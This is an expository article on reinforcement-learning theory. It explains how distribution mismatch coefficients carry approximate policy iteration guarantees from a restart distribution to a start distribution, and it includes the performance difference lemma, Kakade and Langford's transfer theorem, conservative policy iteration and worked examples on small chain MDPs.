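# Distribution-shift coefficients in approximate policy iteration: carrying guarantees from one initial-state distribution to another

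## Decision processes, state distributions and approximate policy iteration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner acts, observes what follows, and looks for a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Policy iteration, a classical method for finding such a rule, alternates between evaluating the current rule and changing it wherever a different action would do better. When a problem has very many states, the learner can only approximate these steps from sampled experience. The states in that experience follow some distribution, and the finished rule may have to work under a different one. A robot arm may practise from thousands of positions, then begin each day's work from the same rest position.

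A distribution-shift coefficient compares the states that a good policy visits with the states that training covers. The training error is multiplied by this coefficient when a guarantee is carried from the training distribution to the one on which the policy has to perform. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used such a ratio to bound the quality of a policy learned by approximate policy iteration. They wrote D for the start distribution on which the policy has to perform and μ for the restart distribution from which the learner trains.

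### Policies and their values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and R for each state s and action a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and a start distribution D. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. In a navigation example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the state is a location, the actions are steps north, south, east and west, and the agent receives the reward at the goal. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

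A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward that arrives t steps from now count γ^t times as much as the same reward now. The value of π from state s is the expected discounted reward

The value of a policy π at a state s is V^π(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and every action is drawn from π.

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so that values lie in [0, R] like single rewards. Many authors leave it out, which makes it easy to misread a bound. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), rewards lie in [0, 1] and values run up to 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ gives normalised ones.

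The state-action value Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ].

The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) measures how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow π than to follow π throughout. It lies between −R and R, and its average over π's own actions is zero in every state. The overall performance of π is V^π(D), the average of V^π(s) over start states s drawn from D.

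Some problems end after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Values are then undiscounted sums of the remaining rewards, and the best action may depend on the step h as well as the state. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) scale the rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, which serves the same purpose as the factor 1 − γ.

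In both settings there is an optimal policy π⋆ that has the highest value from every state; Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the discounted case. π⋆ is therefore best for every start distribution, including D. The choice of start distribution for training matters when the learner cannot represent or find π⋆. Kakade and Langford warn that the policy with the highest value from μ, within some restricted class, may do badly from D.

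### The occupancy measure

To compare two distributions of states, one first has to say which states a policy visits. The discounted occupancy measure d(π, D) is the probability distribution that gives state s the weight

d(π, D)(s) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ],

where s₀ comes from D and the actions come from π. A physical procedure produces exactly this distribution. Start a trajectory from D, follow π, stop at each step with probability 1 − γ, and record the state where the trajectory stops. One such draw costs 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, as Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, points out. The occupancy measure also gives a second formula for performance: V^π(D) is the average reward r(s, a) when s comes from d(π, D) and a from π.

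With a finite horizon there is one occupancy measure per step, d_h(π, D)(s) = Pr(s_h = s), and no discounting.

A chain of three states illustrates both. The learner starts in state 1 and can either stay or advance. Advancing succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the learner in place. Once in state 3, the learner remains there and receives reward R at every step. States 1 and 2 give no reward. Let γ = 0.9 and suppose the learner's policy is always to advance.

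The learner is still in state 1 after t steps with probability (½)^t, so the weight of state 1 is 0.1 · (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.1/0.55, or about 0.182. For state 2, balancing flows is quicker. The learner never starts there, so its weight w₂ equals γ times the weight that moves in or remains, which gives w₂ = 0.9 · (½ · 0.182 + ½ · w₂), or about 0.149. State 3 has the remaining weight, about 0.669. All the reward is in state 3, so the policy's value from the start is 0.669R. With horizon H = 3, the same policy has a separate distribution for each step.

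| Policy and measure | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advance, discounted (γ = 0.9) | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.669 |
| Always advance, step 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always advance, step 2 of 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Always advance, step 3 of 3 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Always stay, discounted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Policy iteration, exact and approximate

Exact policy iteration starts from any policy and repeats two steps. The evaluation step computes Q^π for the current policy π. The improvement step replaces π with the greedy policy, which takes an action that maximizes Q^π(s, a) in each state s.

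Suppose the learner on the chain begins with "always stay". That policy is worth 0 in states 1 and 2 and R in state 3. In state 2, advancing once has state-action value 0.9 · ½ · R = 0.45R, against 0 for staying, so the greedy policy advances there. In state 1 both actions are worth 0, because the old policy would stay in state 2 on arrival, and the tie leaves "stay" in place. In the second evaluation, state 2 is worth 0.818R, which makes advancing from state 1 worth 0.368R, so the second improvement switches state 1 to "advance" as well. The change in policy thus spreads back from the reward one state per round. A third round changes nothing, since "always advance" is optimal.

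Exact policy iteration never lowers the value of any state. In Agarwal and colleagues' proof, taking one greedy action and then following π is at least as good as following π from the start, so taking two greedy actions and then following π is at least as good as taking one, and so on indefinitely. The method also converges quickly, because the largest error in Q over all states and actions falls to at most γ times its previous value in every round. Chi and colleagues calculate that about log(initial error / target error) / (1 − γ) rounds are therefore enough.

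Both steps assume that the learner can compute Q^π for every state and action. When the state space is large, the learner instead fits a function, such as a linear model or a neural network, to sampled returns and acts greedily on the fit. Scherrer treats all the resulting error as error in the improvement step. His approximate greedy step takes a value function and a distribution of states, and returns a policy whose one-step lookahead value is at most ε below the greedy policy's on average over that distribution. The shortfall in a single state may be much larger than ε. (Scherrer writes μ for Kakade and Langford's D, and ν for their μ.)

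### What an error in every state would cost

The older analysis asks for more than a small average. Let Ṽ be an estimate of V^π with |Ṽ(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ ε in every state, and let π′ be the greedy policy for Ṽ. Then, for every state s,

V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) − 2γε/(1 − γ).

Kakade and Langford quote this bound from the textbook literature, and it has a short proof. The policy π′ chooses the action with the highest score (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ E[Ṽ(s′)]. Replacing Ṽ with the true V^π changes each score by at most γε. The chosen action's score may be γε too high and the score of π's own action γε too low, so a single departure from π loses at most 2γε. Since π′ can depart from π at every step, and a loss t steps ahead is discounted by γ^t, the total loss is at most 2γε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

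With γ = 0.9 and value errors of one per cent of R, the greedy policy can lose up to 0.18R. With γ = 0.99, the same errors allow a loss of 1.98R, which is more than the whole range of values, so the bound is vacuous. The bound also limits only how much worse the greedy policy can be than π, the policy just evaluated, and does not guarantee any improvement.

Two related bounds compare the greedy policy with the optimal one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gives a 1994 result of Singh and Yee: if Ṽ is within ε of the optimal value function in every state, the greedy policy falls short of optimal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). Agarwal and colleagues give the corresponding bound for an estimate of the optimal state-action values, which is 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor γ disappears because the greedy policy compares these estimates directly, whereas the error in Ṽ enters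 through the discounted value of the next state. All three bounds require the error to be small in every state.

### Why the training distribution matters

A learner that fits a function to samples cannot check such a condition. It sees states drawn from a training distribution, so it can estimate and reduce only the average error over that distribution. If the average is ε, the error in a state of probability p can be as large as ε/p. With an average of 0.01R, for example, a state that makes up one per cent of the training distribution can have an error of R, so the average does not constrain the error there. More data brings the measured average closer to the true one, but even the true average does not cover states that training never reaches. Li (2025) emphasises in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the learner may never see the same state twice in a large problem, so it depends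 on the fitted function to generalise. *Analyzing Approximate Value Iteration Algorithms* (2017) likewise allows that a uniformly good approximation over all states may be unattainable in large problems.

Munos's bounds for approximate value iteration, a related method, use a weighted average of the error over states, where Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used the maximum. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) describes this contrast. Kakade and Langford require only that a regression on advantages have average error below ε/2, where the error at each state is the worst over actions and the average is over the states the current policy visits from μ. Acting greedily on that regression then comes within ε of the largest average advantage available. Supervised learning can plausibly meet this requirement, which is far weaker than accuracy at every state, but the resulting guarantee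 is tied to one distribution.

The chain shows how the wrong state distribution can hide possible improvements. A learner that follows "always stay" from D sees only state 1. Both actions have value 0 there, so the largest average advantage under the policy's own occupancy measure is zero, and by that test the policy needs no improvement. But its performance is 0, when 0.669R is available. If the learner can restart from a μ that is uniform over the three states, it sees state 2 a third of the time and finds an advantage of 0.45R there, which it can use to improve the policy.

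The usual way to put a number on the difference is the sup-norm of a ratio. For two distributions p and q over states,

‖p/q‖∞ = the largest value of p(s)/q(s) over all states s

The maximum ratio of p to q is the largest value of p(s)/q(s) over the states that at least one of them reaches, or the supremum if there are infinitely many states. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to a state that p visits. It is never below 1, since both distributions sum to one, and it equals 1 only when they are the same. The distribution mismatch coefficient is this maximum ratio when p is the optimal policy's occupancy measure from D and q is μ. On the chain, the coefficient for the uniform μ is 0.669 divided by ⅓, or about 2.0. It is infinite if training stays in state 1.

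### Ways of reaching states

Whether a learner can have a good training distribution depends on how it may interact with the environment. Li's taxonomy has six forms of access:

- A fixed dataset contains transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that someone has already collected, and the learner can add nothing to it.
- With online episodes, the learner submits a policy and observes it run from a state drawn from D.
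- With restarts from μ, the learner may begin a trajectory either from D or from a state drawn from μ.
- A local simulator lets the learner return to any state it has already seen and continue from there.
- A generative model returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action the learner names, whether or not it has seen them.
- Restarts combined with a local simulator, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call hybrid resets, let the learner draw new states from μ and also return to any state it has met.

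These forms of access are partly ordered by strength. A generative model can serve as a local simulator, and both a local simulator and restarts from μ also allow ordinary online episodes. Hybrid resets combine local simulator access with restarts from μ. Kakade and Langford describe a restart distribution as slightly weaker than a generative model but much stronger than "irreversible" experience, in which the learner follows a single trajectory and can never go back. With a fixed dataset or restarts, the guarantees depend on how well the given distribution covers the states that matter, and coverage conditions are assumptions that make this precise.

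The definition of a sample differs too. Li counts one transition as a sample for a fixed dataset or a generative model, and one episode, or part of one, for the other forms. The two counts differ by at most a factor of about H, which matters when comparing exact bounds but not when determining whether the number of samples is polynomial or exponential.

Local simulators, which let an algorithm return to earlier states, are common in practice. *Vine*, a variant of the policy optimisation method TRPO, uses this ability to get better value estimates, and the Go-Explore algorithm uses it to explore difficult Atari games. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) gives both examples and observes that most algorithms ignore this ability. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that earlier guarantees for local simulators were mostly limited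 to linear function approximation. With language models, when the state is a prompt plus the text generated so far, as in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), returning to an earlier state only requires feeding that text to the model again.

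## How a guarantee under one start distribution becomes a guarantee under another

Suppose that a learner has trained from the restart distribution μ, and that its policy π is close to optimal on average over μ. The shortest way to carry this over to the start distribution D rests on a single fact: the optimal policy π⋆ is at least as good as π in every state. The gap g(s) = V^π⋆(s) − V^π(s) is therefore never negative, and

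V^π⋆(D) − V^π(D) = Σ_s D(s) g(s) = Σ_s [D(s)/μ(s)] · μ(s) g(s) ≤ ‖D/μ‖∞ · Σ_s μ(s) g(s).

The last sum is the gap under μ, so the gap under D is at most ‖D/μ‖∞ times as large. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) uses this argument to extend a convergence result from the case D = μ to any pair of distributions.

In general, the bound fails with any smaller multiplier. Let R = 1, let μ be uniform on ten states, and let D always start in state 1, so that the ratio is 10. States 2 to 10 give a reward of 1 at every step, regardless of the action. In state 1 the learner can either receive 1 and move to state 2, or receive 0 and stay, and π always stays. The policy loses 1 in state 1 and nothing in the other states, so its gap is 0.1 under μ and 1 under D. The bound holds with equality whenever all of the loss is in states with the largest ratio, as it is here.

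### Why the gap must not change sign

The inequality can fail if g is negative in some states, because those negative values can cancel positive values in other states under μ but not under D. g can be negative whenever the comparison policy is the best policy in a restricted class instead of π⋆.

Suppose there are two states, and the learner never leaves the one it starts in. Going left gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and going right does the reverse. The policy class contains only a (always left) and b (always right). Let the two start distributions be μ = (0.1, 0.9) and D = (1, 0).

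| Policy | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Value under μ | Value under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, always left | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| b, always right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Optimal, outside the class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy b is the best in the class under μ, so its gap there is zero. Under D it loses to a by 1, the largest loss possible. The ratio ‖D/μ‖∞ is 10, but multiplying the zero gap by any finite ratio gives zero, which cannot bound the loss of 1. The difference V^a − V^b is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, so it averages −0.8 under μ and 1 under D.

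Compared with the optimal policy, b has a gap of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The average gap under μ is 0.1, and ten times that is exactly what b loses under D. So the transfer still works for b, provided the learner knows how far b is from the true optimum. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) uses the same property in a finite-horizon proof, where the gap is nonnegative in every state because π⋆ is optimal.

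The learner rarely has this knowledge. It can estimate V^π(μ) by running π, but it cannot estimate V^π⋆(μ) without already having a policy close to π⋆. It can more easily estimate advantages in the states that training reaches, so a useful transfer result has to start from those advantages.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford connect advantages to values with an exact identity. For any two policies π′ and π and any start distribution D,

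V^π′(D) − V^π(D) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d(π′, D) and a from π′.

The advantages are those of the old policy π, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy π′. Neither policy has to be optimal.

For the proof, follow a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of π′ from D. The value of π at the first state can be written as a telescoping sum,

V^π(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t [ V^π(s_t) − γ V^π(s_{t+1}) ],

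since every term after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Subtracting this from the normalised return of the trajectory, Σ_t γ^t (1 − γ) r(s_t, a_t), leaves

Σ_t γ^t [ (1 − γ) r(s_t, a_t) + γ V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ].

Once s_t and a_t are fixed, the expected value of the bracket is Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t), which is the advantage A^π(s_t, a_t). Taking expectations over the whole trajectory therefore gives

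V^π′(D) − V^π(D) = Σ_t γ^t E[ A^π(s_t, a_t) ].

The occupancy measure d(π′, D) puts weight (1 − γ)γ^t on step t, so the sum equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage under that measure, which proves the lemma.

Kakade (2003) gives the intuition in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent follows π except at a single step, where it takes its action from π′, its performance changes by the average advantage of that action. If it takes its action from π′ at every step, the total change is the sum of these contributions over the states that π′ visits. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same idea in its proof, changing one policy into the other a step at a time. With a finite horizon H, the difference in performance is the sum over steps h of the average advantage at step h, with s drawn from d_h(π′, D).

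Xiao proves the lemma by recursion instead. The difference V^π′(s) − V^π(s) equals the average advantage of π′ in s plus γ times the expected difference at the next state. Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly produces the same discounted sum.

To check the lemma on the three-state chain from the previous section, let π be "always stay" and π′ be "always advance", with γ = 0.9. The only positive advantage is 0.45R, for advancing from state 2, and π′ gives that state a weight of 0.149. The lemma gives a difference in value of 10 · 0.149 · 0.45R, or about 0.67R. This correctly equals the full value of "always advance", since "always stay" is worth nothing from state 1.

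The lemma also explains why training only from D fails on that chain. Kakade and Langford distinguish two averages of the same advantages. If π shifts a small part of its probability towards another policy, V^π(D) changes in proportion to that policy's average advantage over d(π, D), the states that π visits now. The distance from π to the optimum is proportional to the average over d(π⋆, D), the states that an optimal policy visits. For "always stay", the first average is zero and the second is 0.067R.

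Kakade calls this the "mismeasure" of reinforcement learning and compares it with supervised learning, where training and test examples usually come from the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the test distribution is d(π⋆, D), which the learner may not know.

### The transfer theorem

Let m(s) be the largest advantage in state s, the maximum of A^π(s, a) over all actions a. It is never negative: the advantages average to zero over π's own actions, so at least one of them is zero or more. The best average advantage that any policy can have over the states π visits from μ is then Σ_s d(π, μ)(s) m(s), and the greedy policy attains it. Kakade and Langford's theorem starts from the assumption that this quantity is below ε. For every start distribution D it follows that

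V^π⋆(D) − V^π(D) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · ‖d(π⋆, D)/d(π, μ)‖∞ ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · ‖d(π⋆, D)/μ‖∞.

The ratio on the right is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) named it in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, and the proof here follows the same order as theirs.

1. By the performance difference lemma, the gap under D equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A^π(s, a), with s from d(π⋆, D) and a from π⋆.
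2. In each state, the average advantage of π⋆'s actions is at most m(s). The gap is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d(π⋆, D)(s) m(s).
3. Multiplying and dividing each term by d(π, μ)(s) turns the sum into Σ_s [d(π⋆, D)(s)/d(π, μ)(s)] · d(π, μ)(s) m(s).
4. Replacing every ratio in the sum with the largest one can only increase it, because no m(s) is negative.
5. What remains of the sum is Σ_s d(π, μ)(s) m(s), which is below ε by assumption. This proves the first inequality.
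6. The occupancy measure satisfies d(π, μ)(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) in every state. Putting the smaller quantity in the denominator gives the second inequality.

Step 6 follows from the definition of the occupancy measure, whose first term is (1 − γ) Pr(s₀ = s) and whose other terms cannot be negative. Kakade and Langford print this inequality backwards in their proof and in the remark after it. Their first statement of the result has it right, and so does Xiao.

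Step 4 is the simple transfer from the start of this section, with m replacing g and occupancy measures replacing start distributions. The learner now only has to establish that no action offers much improvement, on average, in the states it reaches from μ, without determining how far it is from the optimum. The next section describes an algorithm that can find such a policy.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a policy with small advantages under d(π, μ) has a guarantee for every D at once, and only the coefficient depends on D. The learner does not need to know D during training.

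### Where the two factors come from

The first 1/(1 − γ) comes from the lemma, because a small loss at each step accumulates over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This factor would remain even if the learner had perfect control over every state. Kakade derives a bound of ε/(1 − γ), with no mismatch coefficient, for a policy whose advantages are all at most ε. The mismatch coefficient and the second 1/(1 − γ) arise because the learner controls only an average over states.

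The second 1/(1 − γ) enters at step 6. The learner restarts from μ but averages advantages over d(π, μ), the distribution of states that π visits from there. A policy may leave the restart states at once and never come back. Only a fraction 1 − γ of the occupancy measure is guaranteed to come from μ itself, so an advantage in a restart state may keep as little as 1 − γ of the weight it has under μ.

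The bound has the same form for unnormalised values. Leaving the factor 1 − γ out of the definition of value multiplies both the gap and ε by 1/(1 − γ), so the coefficient and both factors stay the same. However, an error of 0.01 is a much weaker result for normalised values than for unnormalised ones.

### A chain of ten states

Suppose there are ten states in a row. In each of the first nine, the learner can stay or move one state to the right, and the move always succeeds. Once in the tenth state, the learner stays there and receives a reward of R at every step. The other states give no reward. Let γ = 0.9 and let D put all its weight on state 1. The optimal policy always moves right.

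The optimal policy reaches state k at step k − 1, so d(π⋆, D)(k) = 0.1 · 0.9^(k−1) for the first nine states, falling from 0.1 in state 1 to about 0.043 in state 9. The remaining probability, 0.9⁹ or about 0.387, is on state 10, and it equals the value of the optimal policy from D in units of R.

If μ is uniform, every state has probability 0.1, and the largest ratio is 10 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.87, at state 10. With 1/(1 − γ)² = 100, the second inequality bounds the loss by about 387ε. If μ equals d(π⋆, D), the coefficient is 1 and the bound is 100ε. If μ equals D, nine of the ten states that the optimal policy visits have probability zero under μ, so the coefficient is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

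The first inequality can be much sharper because it depends on the current policy. For example, if π stays put in every state, then d(π, μ) equals μ and the second factor disappears. For the uniform μ, the bound becomes about 38.7ε.

| Restart distribution μ | Mismatch coefficient | Bound for any policy | Bound for "stay put" | Best average advantage over "stay put" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.87 | 387ε | 38.7ε | 0.09R |
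| d(π⋆, D) | 1 | 100ε | 10ε | 0.039R |
| D | infinite | none | none | 0 |

The last column compares these bounds with the true loss, which is 0.387R in every row. The only positive advantage over "stay put" is 0.9R, for moving right from state 9. If μ equals d(π⋆, D), the measured ε of 0.039R gives a bound of 0.387R, which equals the true loss. With uniform restarts, the bound is 38.7 · 0.09R, or about 3.5R, which is nine times the true loss and larger than the whole range of values.

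Most of that slack comes from taking the maximum over all states in step 4. The largest ratio is at state 10, where all actions are equally good, so m(10) = 0 and the tenth term of the sum is zero whatever its ratio. Over the other nine states the largest ratio is 1, at state 1, and using it would reduce the bound to 0.9R. Ignoring where the advantages lie keeps the coefficient simple but can make the bound far too loose.

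With restarts from D, the measured advantage is zero, so no bound proportional to ε could cover the loss. A policy can still be good when the coefficient is infinite, as the policy that always moves right is optimal from D whatever μ is.

A small change to the chain shows the effect of the second factor. We add an action that takes the learner from any of the first nine states back to state 1, and let π always choose it. Like "stay put", this policy has value zero from state 1 and loses 0.387R. But a learner that restarts in state 9 now leaves after one step, so the occupancy of state 9 falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The best average advantage therefore falls from 0.09R to 0.009R. The same loss looks smaller in training by a factor of ten, which is 1/(1 − γ) for γ = 0.9.

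The bound also worsens quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy spends over 91 per cent of its discounted time in state 10. The coefficient for uniform restarts rises to 9.1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² rises to 10,000, and the bound becomes about 91,000ε. No policy can lose more than R, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00001R, compared with 0.0026R when γ = 0.9.

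### The premises

The theorem requires ε to bound the advantage of every possible policy, including policies that the learner cannot represent. This keeps m(s) from going negative. In the two-state example with policies a and b, going left has an advantage over b of 1 − γ in state 1 and −(1 − γ) in state 2. A learner that can only choose between a and b finds that a has an average advantage of −0.8(1 − γ) under μ, and stops as if b could not be improved. If it could pick the best action in each state separately, it would find an average advantage of 0.1(1 − γ).

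Scherrer and Geist (2013), in *Policy Search*, add this difference to ε as a separate term in the bound. The term is the average shortfall of the best policy in the class relative to the unrestricted greedy policy, maximized over current policies in the class. For the class of all mixtures of a and b, it is 0.1(1 − γ). Neither state can be left, so b's occupancy measure from μ is μ, and only one factor 1/(1 − γ) applies. With a ratio of 10, the bound is 1, exactly b's loss. More samples can reduce ε but not the extra term, which depends only on the class, μ and the decision process. The term is zero if the class contains every deterministic policy.

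Li proved that a policy class can still require exponentially many trajectories even when it contains the optimal policy. A later section discusses this result.

Kakade gives a different transfer that does survive a restricted class. Let q be any distribution over states, such as d(π, μ), and suppose that no policy in the class has an average advantage above ε under q. Then for every π′ in the class,

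V^π′(D) − V^π(D) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + R/(1 − γ) · Σ_s |d(π′, D)(s) − q(s)|.

The proof requires no assumption about signs, because it bounds how much any average can change when the distribution changes. However, the second term does not shrink with ε. On the ten-state chain with uniform restarts and a policy that stays put, the sum of absolute differences from d(π⋆, D) is about 0.57, so the second term alone is 5.7R. For the bound to fall below R, this sum must be less than 1 − γ. The ratio form allows large differences between the distributions, but it requires the maximal advantages to be nonnegative.

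Kakade and Langford also take the comparator to be an optimal policy. The simple transfer of value gaps requires this, but the theorem does not. Scherrer and Geist observe that the proof works for any comparator π′, with d(π′, D) in place of d(π⋆, D), because the actions of any policy have an average advantage of at most m(s). This matters when μ misses states that the optimal policy visits. Suppose the optimal policy passes through a corridor that training never reaches, and another policy avoids the corridor and achieves 95 per cent of the optimal value. The mismatch coefficient is infinite, but the same ratio for the second policy may be small, in which case the learner has a guarantee relative to that policy.

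Finally, μ must give positive probability to every state the comparator visits. Uniform restarts ensure this in a finite problem, and as Xiao notes, the coefficient is then at most the number of states. This bound is useful when there are only a few states, such as ten, but it is too large to help much in a board game with a huge number of positions.

### Choosing the restart distribution

The ideal μ is d(π⋆, D), which reduces the coefficient to 1. But a learner that could sample from this distribution would already have a good deal of information about the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of results of this type, therefore lists Kakade and Langford's result under methods that assume "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". This description fits the best case, but the theorem also gives a weaker guarantee for any other μ with a finite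 coefficient.

Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. Kakade thinks such knowledge is often available, because engineers usually have some idea of the trajectory a robot should follow, and the theory of queueing networks describes which operating regimes are stable. This doesn't require knowing which actions to take in those states. μ only has to give the states enough weight, since halving μ on the state with the largest ratio doubles the coefficient.

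*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) shows how much the choice of starting states for training can matter. In its experiment, a robot arm learned to insert a rod into a hole, with training episodes that began from three kinds of state: reaching for the rod, holding it in a stable grasp, and close to the goal. With all three, success rates were between 96 and 100 per cent. Without the near-goal states, success from both other kinds of start fell to zero in all three training runs. Leaving out the reaching states made almost no difference to success from the other two. Without the stable-grasp states, success averaged 64 per cent from reaching states and 81 per cent from near-goal states, because one of the three runs collapsed.

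This fits the theorem, since every successful insertion must pass through near-goal states. But it doesn't test the bound, because nobody measured the coefficient, and a policy that starts elsewhere could in principle have found the near-goal states by itself. The experiment also covers only one task, with three runs per setting.

If little is known about the optimal policy, a broad μ is the natural choice. For uniform restarts over n states, the coefficient is n times the largest probability that d(π⋆, D) gives to any one state. It is close to 1 if the optimal policy spreads its time evenly, and close to n if it spends nearly all of its time in one state. Kakade and Langford infer that in large state spaces, optimal policies that visit a sizeable fraction of the states are easier to learn than others.

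They also suggest mixing in some of D, by restarting from (1 − β)μ + βD for a small β. When training starts only from μ, an update that raises V^π(μ) may temporarily lower V^π(D). Giving D some weight allows updates to improve V^π(D) as well. The mixture can increase the coefficient, but only by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β), because it gives every state at least 1 − β times its probability under μ. On the ten-state chain with uniform restarts and β = 0.1, the coefficient rises from 3.87 to 4.30.

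Kakade and Langford do not prove that the mixture helps, and they say it cannot help when the best average advantage under D is small. The ten-state chain is initially such a case. Exact policy iteration from "stay put" again works back from the reward one state per round, so V^π(D) stays at zero for the first eight rounds. Uniform restarts reveal an available improvement in each of those rounds.

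## What the ratio costs conservative policy iteration in samples and iterations

The transfer theorem applies to any policy that leaves little average advantage to gain over the states it visits when started from μ. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced with the theorem, finds such a policy in a bounded number of rounds. The mismatch coefficient determines how small the remaining advantage must be, and therefore how many rounds and samples the learner may need.

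### One round of the algorithm

For a current policy π and a candidate π′, the policy advantage is

Ā(π′) = Σ_s d(π, μ)(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A^π(s, a),

the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that π visits from μ. Let OPT be its largest value over all policies. The algorithm relies on an approximate greedy policy chooser, a subroutine that returns some π′ with Ā(π′) ≥ OPT − ε. A regression on advantages with a small average error can serve as the chooser. Each round then has four steps.

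1. The chooser returns a candidate π′.
2. The learner uses restarts from μ to compute an estimate Â of Ā(π′) that is accurate to within ε/3.
3. If Â is below 2ε/3, the learner stops and returns π.
4. Otherwise it replaces π with the mixture (1 − α)π + απ′, where α = (1 − γ)(Â − ε/3)/(4R), and begins another round.

The mixture takes its action from π′ with probability α at every step, and from π otherwise.

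For step 2, the learner draws a state s from d(π, μ) by restarting from μ and stopping at random. It then picks one of the n actions uniformly at random, takes it in s, and follows π to obtain a sampled return Q̂. The sample is n · Q̂ · (π′(a | s) − π(a | s)), where the factor n corrects for the uniform choice of action. The learner has to cut the return off at some point, which biases the sample slightly, so Kakade and Langford run each trajectory long enough to keep the bias below ε/6.

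### Why the step is small

Let M be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the candidate's actions. For every α between 0 and 1, the new policy satisfies

V^new(μ) − V^π(μ) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ Ā(π′) − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The proof treats the mixture as a coin toss at every step, where heads, with probability α, means taking an action from π′. By the performance difference lemma, the change in value is the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions. Actions from π contribute zero on average, so each step contributes α times the average advantage of π′ over the states reached. Until the first head, those states have the same distribution as under π. If this held at every step, the total would be α/(1 − γ) · Ā(π′). After a head the distribution may differ, which can lower the average by at most 2M. The probability of a head before step t is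 1 − (1 − α)^t, and summing the possible losses over all steps gives the second term.

That term has an extra factor of α, so the gain outweighs it when α is small. Since M is at most R and the denominator is at least 1 − γ, choosing α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/(8R). With this α, the learner takes on average at most one action from π′ every 4/(1 − γ) steps.

With α = 1, the bound becomes (Ā − 2γM)/(1 − γ). Because Ā never exceeds M, the bound cannot be positive when γ is ½ or more. An exactly greedy policy would still be no worse than the policy it replaces, but an approximately greedy one can be much worse.

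Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.9. In state 1 the learner receives a reward of 0.5 per step and can stay or move to state 2. It can never leave state 2, where a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. The current policy stays in state 1 and takes the good action in state 2. State 1 has probability 0.99 under μ. Moving has an advantage of 0.45, and the bad action has an advantage of −0.1. A candidate that moves in state 1 but takes the bad action in state 2 has a policy advantage of 0.4445, against a maximum of 0.4455, so even a very accurate chooser may return it. The bad action barely lowers the policy advantage because the current policy seldom visits state 2, but a full step to the candidate sends the learner there permanently, where it receives no reward.

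| Mixture weight α | Value from μ |
|---|---|
| 0 (current policy) | 0.505 |
| 0.011 (the algorithm's step) | 0.549 |
| 0.15 (about the best) | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 (full step) | 0.050 |

The algorithm's step gains 0.044, and the bound guarantees at least 0.025. A larger step would have gained more, but this cannot be determined from the policy advantage alone.

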